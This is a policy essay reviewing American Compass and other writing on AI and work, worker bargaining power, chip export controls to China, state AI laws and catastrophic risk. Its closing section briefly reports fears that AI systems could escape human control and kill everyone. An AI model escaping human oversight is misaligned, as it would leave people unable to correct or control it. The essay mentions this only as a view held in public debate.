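Workers' expectations of AI are more pessimistic than the employment figures. The subtitle of American Compass's survey "Why the AI Pessimism?" reports that Americans "fear worse jobs." Two-thirds of the 1,533 workers Ipsos surveyed for the Groundwork Collaborative in June 2026 expected AI to make work worse, and only 6 percent thought workers would be the main beneficiaries, according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026). People worry less about themselves. In EIG's *Peeling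 the AI Anxiety Onion*, 24 percent of workers saw a direct threat to their own career, while 42 percent saw one to jobs in general. These answers support Cass's political point that people won't welcome a technology if they expect others to keep the gains, though they don't show what AI will do to employment.

### Slowing AI or steering it

The collection's most useful disagreement is in "What AI Might Mean for Workers," an American Compass discussion in which Cass and Griswold talked with Jack Clark and Matt Sigelman. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Sigelman is president of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market.

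Cass asked whether regulators should ever slow AI down, since globalization had done much of its damage by moving faster than workers could adapt and AI might do the same. Clark wanted better data first. He thought programmers could probably move into other work but was less sure about copywriters, and he did not rule out slowing adoption in some professions. He also warned that such rules accumulate and are hard to remove, as happened with nuclear power. Clark's company sells AI, so he has an interest in the answer, but his warning may still be right.

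Sigelman said that slowing down would only give an advantage to foreign firms. This is a good argument for car parts makers, which compete with those firms, but a much weaker one for a hospital in Ohio, which won't lose patients to foreign hospitals if it takes an extra three years to automate its billing.

The group also disagreed about whether anyone can choose augmentation over automation. Griswold thinks AI companies, employers, workers and policymakers all can. Clark was doubtful, because AI companies sell general systems that customers adapt, and Anthropic had gone back and forth on how far it could influence the balance between the two. Sigelman's data showed that the jobs with the most automation also had the most augmentation, and he thought employers had more control than AI companies did.

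Clark and Sigelman seem closer to the truth here. A law firm can use the same model to help a junior lawyer check more contracts or to avoid hiring her, and the model's maker may never know which. The firm has a choice, as Griswold says, but it competes with other firms that may choose the cheaper option.

Clark suggested judging how serious the problem is by how much revenue a dollar spent on AI brings in and how many people it takes to earn it. If the dollar brings in $5 and requires a lot of people's work, the economy will stay fairly normal. If it brings in $100 and requires almost nobody, as many AI researchers expect, everything will change, and governments might consider taxing automation or subsidizing displaced workers. The number of people matters more than the revenue, because a business that earned $100 on the dollar and still needed a large staff would be wonderful for workers,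 especially if they had a union.

### Living on a check

Griswold rejects the idea that AI could end the need for work while cash payments support everyone. He thinks it repeats the mistake policymakers made with globalization, when they assumed they could compensate people for losing decent jobs. He quotes the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi, who draws on George Orwell to argue that people who can't work are often miserable even when they have what they need, and that rich people who could stop working mostly don't. In *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, a conversation published by Mounk, the economist David Autor also says that a check can't make up for lost dignity.

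One reply is that people can find the benefits of work elsewhere. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) calls this a common response, and Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, describes a growing consensus that relationships are what will be left. The reply has some merit, because Griswold's evidence comes from people without work in a society where nearly everyone else has it. A laid-off machinist loses his workmates and his standing while his neighbors keep theirs, and he might feel differently if they were out of work too. Many retired people live happily on a pension, although they can look back on decades of work.

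A better reply is that Griswold is right about dignity, but people's need to be useful doesn't guarantee that employers will need them. If employers don't, refusing to give cash to the unemployed would leave them poor as well as idle. Cass's wage subsidy, which adds to the paychecks of low-wage workers, wouldn't help people without jobs either. Democracy Journal's center-left *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* handles this problem more carefully, because it shares Griswold's preference for work but also plans for a lasting fall in demand for labor.

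### What workers could bargain for

The contributors' remedies differ. In American Compass' *High Wages and Technological Innovation*, Michael Lind calls for higher wages because they force employers to invest in better machines. He cites a University of Zurich study in which a 1 percent wage increase led to a 2 to 5 percent increase in the use of labor-saving technology, and mentions that Chipotle tested an avocado-peeling robot after California raised its minimum wage.

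This is good evidence that high wages speed up automation, but it is unlikely to reassure workers who fear automation. Lind accepts that dockworkers and typesetters lost out, and expects new jobs in nursing, home care and the skilled trades. He also quotes Daron Acemoglu's finding that scarce labor encourages inventions that save labor and discourages those that complement it. If that holds for AI, the high wages Lind favors would work against the augmentation of workers that Griswold hopes for.

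Manley would give workers a say inside the firm. Unions represent fewer than 6 percent of private-sector workers and can usually bargain with only one company at a time, so he proposes elected works councils, worker seats on corporate boards, and wage boards that set standards for a whole industry. Congress would first have to loosen a ban on employer funding for worker organizations, which Rubio and Vance tried to do as senators in 2024.

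Griswold also favors board seats and says research shows they lead to larger and smarter investments. Manley gives a fuller account of the research, which finds that in Germany and most of Scandinavia, where such seats are common, they increase business investment but not pay, output or layoffs. This should reassure employers who expect worker directors to ruin them. It is disappointing for workers, since the seats were meant in large part to give them a larger share of the gains, and the extra investment could be in the machines they fear.

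Jack Moriarty of the Lafayette Square Institute proposes making workers owners through employee stock ownership plans. Such a plan borrows money to buy a company's shares, the company repays the loan from its earnings, and the workers receive the shares without putting in savings. About three million Americans are in these plans at privately held firms. In American Compass' *Don’t Rage Against the Machines—Own Them*, Moriarty cites a 2024 study of factories in which employee-owned firms were more likely to adopt robots. Factories that adopted robots also hired more people afterwards, whoever owned them, so ownership probably doesn't explain the hiring. Firms that choose employee ownership may also already differ from others.

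Rouen and Weiss (2026) report in *The Management Practices That Make Employee Ownership Pay Off* that, since 2022, companies that gave shares to all their staff have paid more than $1.3 billion to 41,000 employees below executive rank. That averages about $32,000 each. But employee ownership plans give workers a stake in their own employer, not in whatever replaces it. If AI puts a translation agency out of business, the translators who own it lose their savings in the firm along with their jobs.

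Sean O'Brien, the president of the Teamsters, tells Cass in American Compass' *On Implementation and Innovation* that the union objects to how companies introduce technology, not to technology itself. He has the most concrete proposal because his union already uses it. The Teamsters' contract with UPS requires the company to discuss new technology with the union well in advance, and if the two sides can't agree on creating full-time jobs, an arbitrator decides.

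O'Brien's union, the Teamsters, opposes driverless trucks. O'Brien complained to Colorado's governor about the veto of a bill requiring human operators, and Finn, in *AI Policy and Implementation Must Be Worker First*, promises to fight autonomous vehicles "with full force." Cass's example of a driver who gets home for dinner hasn't persuaded the union. O'Brien also expects AI to destroy many white-collar jobs, and he advises unions to demand a share of the savings rather than sympathize with the workers who lose their jobs. That is sensible advice for his members, but some workers can gain power while others become worse off.

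Training is the least controversial remedy. Ashwin Lalendran and Brent Parton want policymakers to redesign workforce programs to connect workers with technology companies. Sigelman would build on skills people already have, and keep helping them after they first take a worse job to get by. Manley likes a bill from Senator Tom Cotton that would pay employers up to $9,000 for each worker they train. All of these proposals depend on guessing which jobs will last, which has proved difficult. The number of travel agents fell by 70 percent between 2000 and 2020 and then, Sigelman notes, recovered more than half of the loss.

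A deeper problem with relying on worker power is that strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI may reduce that need. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* accepts that displacement will make organizing harder but argues that it also makes organizing more necessary. Technology can change how much power workers have, though the collection mostly treats power as something that shapes technology. If workers' leverage is likely to shrink, those who still have some should use it soon and ask for things that last longer than a raise, such as shares or a contract that provides for an arbitrator.

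## Who should control AI: chip sales to China, state laws and safety

American Compass's writers want workers to have more say over how their employers use AI. On national security, they want Congress to have more say over what technology companies sell abroad, especially Nvidia, the leading designer of the chips that train and run AI models. They favor export controls (government limits on sales to foreign buyers) on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

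### The case for a ban

American Compass sets out its position most fully in *Stop Selling the Rope: Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*, a late 2025 paper that calls for a complete ban on selling these goods to China.

The argument starts from America's lead in AI chips. Three American companies do more than 75 percent of the world's advanced chip design, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China produces very few chips by comparison. Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, including about 650,000 of the stronger 910C model. American output that year was equivalent to 3.67 million Nvidia B300 chips. American Compass counts one B300 as roughly five 910Cs, so American output was equivalent to about 18 million 910Cs, or 23 for every Ascend chip Huawei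 made.

That ratio depends heavily on the conversion. The paper also cites an estimate that 300,000 910Cs match 100,000 of Nvidia's slightly older B200s. At three to one instead of five to one, American output would equal 11 million 910Cs and the ratio would be about 14. The lead is very large either way, but it measures only one year's production. The paper puts the American share of the world's installed computing power at 75 percent and China's at 14 percent, or about five to one. The installed gap is smaller partly because American firms sell chips worldwide, including to China. Developers reportedly trained only two of 22 notable Chinese models on Chinese chips.

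The next premise is that nobody can separate China's civilian uses of AI from its military ones. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, Beijing draws on private firms and universities to build up its armed forces, and the People's Liberation Army has reportedly asked several times for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The premise is reasonable, since American officials can't check what a Chinese data center is computing. But an army needs far fewer chips than an economy does, and smugglers could probably supply many of them, so a ban would be more certain to hold back Chinese industry than the Chinese military.

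American Compass also wants to restrict China's access to chip factories. It expects the country with more computing power to gain an advantage in fields ranging from drug research to logistics. It also says chips are scarce, so selling one to China may leave an American buyer without one.

American Compass's last premise, drawn from history, is that Beijing follows the same steps each time: it acquires a technology, learns to make it at home, dominates the market, then uses that dominance as a weapon. In 2000 the Clinton administration called China's entry into the World Trade Organization "A Clear Win for U.S. High Technology." China now makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels and 75 percent of its lithium-ion batteries, and processes 90 percent of its rare earths.

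This history is a better argument against selling chipmaking machines than against selling chips. Solar companies lost their lead after the manufacturing moved to China, and the know-how went with it. A company that runs Nvidia chips in a data center learns very little about how to make them. American Compass separately argues that chips would be a "bridge," giving China computing power until its own industry is ready. That may well be true, but it doesn't depend on what happened to solar panels.

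The paper makes five recommendations:

1. Ban sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese entities, including shell companies and customers who use the chips remotely. The ban would cover all data-center chips.
2. Ban sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. If allies won't join in, use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets Washington restrict foreign companies' sales of goods that depend on American technology.
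3. Give more money to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces the controls. The profits from three reported smuggling cases came to more than double its yearly enforcement budget.
4. Require technology that verifies where controlled chips and machines are.
5. Set up a secure channel for people who want to report smuggling.

### Would a ban help Huawei?

Critics of export controls reply that Chinese customers who can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, and that Huawei will use the money to catch up. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Export Controls* says the controls have sped up China's drive to make its own chips. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) makes the same criticism and favors speeding up American progress over obstructing China's. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's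 *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) supports delaying China's progress but also wants to keep China dependent on American technology for as long as possible.

American Compass answers that Beijing wants its own chips for political reasons and will pay for them whatever America sells. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* gives this good support, tracing the policy back more than a decade, to well before the 2022 controls. But the answer leaves out Chinese customers. If a cloud company that prefers Nvidia's chips has to buy from Huawei, its orders help pay Huawei's engineers. Controls probably speed up Chinese chipmaking somewhat, so they make sense only if China loses more from the chips it goes without than it gains from that faster progress.

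American Compass cited a forecast that a shortage of high-speed memory would limit Huawei to 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. That was too low as a guide to Huawei's total output, since Huawei is reportedly making 750,000 of a newer chip, the Ascend 950PR, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026). Adjusted for quality, that is still less than 1 percent of the production of American-designed chips. By American Compass's figures, the share in 2025 was about 4 percent. The two estimates use different methods and both come from supporters of controls, so they don't establish that Huawei is falling further behind. But they give little support to the prediction in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* that Chinese chipmakers will soon compete with American ones around the world.

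Critics also say that a ban costs American firms revenue. This objection is weak while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell to other buyers, but it is stronger for toolmakers. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. ASML, a Dutch company, would bear most of that cost, which helps explain why allies have been slow to match American rules.

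American Compass has a harder time explaining why American models are only months ahead when the United States has five times China's computing power. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, who wants stronger action against China, cited an Epoch AI estimate in testimony to a House committee that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023 (Mahmood 2026). Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that controls on hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI.

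Supporters of the controls have two decent replies. One is that China gets around them. According to reports cited in a letter that Griswold signed, China trained Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia chips, at least partly on Chinese soil. The other is that a country needs chips to run a model as well as to train it. China's best model could be only three months behind, and China could still have far too little computing power to put it in every office. The second reply is better, but it supports the controls as a way to limit how widely China uses AI, not as a way to keep its best models far behind.

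### From the paper to the defense bill

Government policy first moved away from what American Compass wanted. The Trump administration banned sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again a few months later. On January 13, 2026, it went further and began reviewing applications to sell the much stronger H200 case by case, instead of presuming it should refuse them (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). The government would in effect take a 25 percent fee, and China could buy up to half as many of each chip as American customers bought. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) estimated that this limit could have allowed almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than all the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025.

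Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* based its case for loosening chip export controls on the claim that AI progress had plateaued. Models released since then have disproved that claim.

Cass testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee the day after the rule came out. He opened by reading a passage on denying adversaries computing power, then admitted he had copied it from the administration's AI Action Plan. In the statement American Compass published, he accused business executives of reshaping policy for short-term profit and told Congress to take back control of it. He also complained that the industry contradicts itself, sometimes claiming that American technology will make China permanently dependent and sometimes that China is catching up so fast that American firms may as well make money while they can. He is right that both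 claims can't be true, but a critic of the ban could rely on just one of them.

Few H200s seem to have reached China under the rule. CSIS found that Nvidia expected no meaningful shipments soon because both governments were restricting them. Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed chips. This supports American Compass's view that Beijing won't let itself become dependent on American technology, but it also suggests that China is less desperate for the chips than the paper claims.

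On August 27, 2026, Griswold and two allies, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation and Steve Chartan of Heritage Action, asked House leaders to put three bills into the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2027. Their letter, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), notes that all three had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee easily.

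The AI OVERWATCH Act (42–2 in committee) would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act (42–0) would require location checks. The MATCH Act (36–8), which covers chipmaking machines, would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, after which Washington could impose them through the Foreign Direct Product Rule. This closely resembles the paper's suggestion that allies get a chance to act before the United States acts alone.

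American Compass is accepting weaker restrictions than it proposed. It called for a ban on H200 sales, while the OVERWATCH Act could still allow sales that don't help an adversary's military or reduce American supply. Negotiators have also softened the MATCH Act, so that ASML would need permission to service restricted machines in China rather than being banned from doing so. O'Bagy, who handles AI policy for the industry group TechNet, still thinks the bills go too far, and warns that location tracking would raise costs and create privacy and security problems.

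The bills gained support in November because news broke that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Think tanks had little to do with the increase. Lawmakers told Reuters that the news made the bills likelier to pass (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). On December 3 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). The same day the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, endorsed adding the bills to the defense package. Scott's approval was the last one needed, according to Faisal, but Congress had yet to vote on the package.

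### Littlejohn on the nation and the market

Littlejohn had stated the principle behind all this in *An America First agenda for AI?*, a February 2025 WORLD column on Vice President Vance's speech to an AI summit in Paris. He asks whether Vance wanted American dominance in AI to serve national security or the market. He thinks an agenda that really put America first would put national interests above market ones, and he doubts that the administration is ready for that with technology executives "lining up outside the Oval Office."

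He compares AI to nuclear energy. Both can do great good and great harm, and in both cases America had a narrow lead over an authoritarian rival. He allows that too much worry about safety could be dangerous if it let the rival win. But Washington tightly controlled even private nuclear power, while companies are now putting AI into everything as fast as they can.

Nuclear power is an awkward model for a movement that wants more industry, given Jack Clark's warning about how nuclear rules piled up. Littlejohn's analogy is also a better argument for the chip bills than for licensing software. Governments could control nuclear technology because inspectors can count uranium. Anyone can copy a model's files, but chips are much more like uranium because they are physical objects and only a few companies make them.

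By September 2025 he saw a "gaping chasm" between social conservatives and the pro-technology right. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* describes two events in Washington on the same day. At a White House dinner, two dozen technology leaders flattered the president. A few blocks away, at the National Conservatism Conference, Senator Hawley warned that AI "threatens the common man's liberty." Another speaker, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, called AI developers "betrayers of our species."

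Littlejohn doesn't go that far. He thinks people can condemn the companies' business model, or the wish to transcend human nature, without condemning the technology, and that politics should decide its direction. He also seems to like a proposal from Michael Toscano, a campaigner for children's safety online, that the administration bring both camps into the government and make them negotiate.

The chip bills have divided the right differently from the disputes over chatbots and children. Hammond's foundation belongs to the pro-technology right, yet he signed the same letter as Griswold and Heritage Action. Lawfare reported that the White House's AI czar criticized the OVERWATCH Act and that conservative influencers attacked it. Someone who wants America to build AI as fast as possible has good reason to keep chips away from China, so the two camps in those other disputes can work together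 on exports.

### State laws

They are less likely to agree about preemption, meaning a federal law or policy that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

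The case for a single national rule is serious. A company usually offers the same model in every state, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for people who never voted for its legislators. A start-up with ten employees also can't afford the lawyers that big firms can hire to follow fifty sets of rules. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that AI innovators were "getting squeezed" (Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony*). Anyone who thinks of AI as a contest with China, as American Compass does, should also see some sense in having Congress set the rules.

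Littlejohn doesn't discuss preemption in either column, but his nuclear comparison is relevant to it. Congress preempted most state regulation of reactor safety and put a strong federal agency in charge. The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI without putting anyone else in charge.

Griswold's history of child labor also supports this objection. States limited children's factory work for decades before Congress did. If Congress had forbidden state laws in 1900 and promised a national standard later, many children would have grown up working in the mills before the standard took effect. States have also passed many of the laws that now protect children online, including the Texas age-verification law. A national rule with real protections for children would answer most of this objection.

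### Catastrophic risk

In its chip paper, American Compass warns that China might get ahead in AI. People who worry about catastrophic risk are more afraid that AI systems will escape human control, whoever builds them. Cass has interviewed two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, on the podcast. They believe that building superhuman AI with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and they want an international agreement to stop it. Their view is very different from Cass's own published forecast that AI would change the economy slowly. Cass has also interviewed Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden.

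Littlejohn is closer to the worriers. He calls AI "perhaps the most powerful technology in history," says it isn't "safetyism" to point out its dangers, and says people can still steer it "for now." But the dangers he names in the two columns are mostly to children, jobs and human dignity.

The two fears can lead to opposite policies. If the main danger is a Chinese lead, America should build as fast as it can. But an American lead reduces the danger of losing control of AI only if Americans use it to be more careful, and a race makes that harder. The Chip Security Act could be useful against either danger, because a government would need to know where the chips are before it could limit the largest training runs, at home or by treaty.
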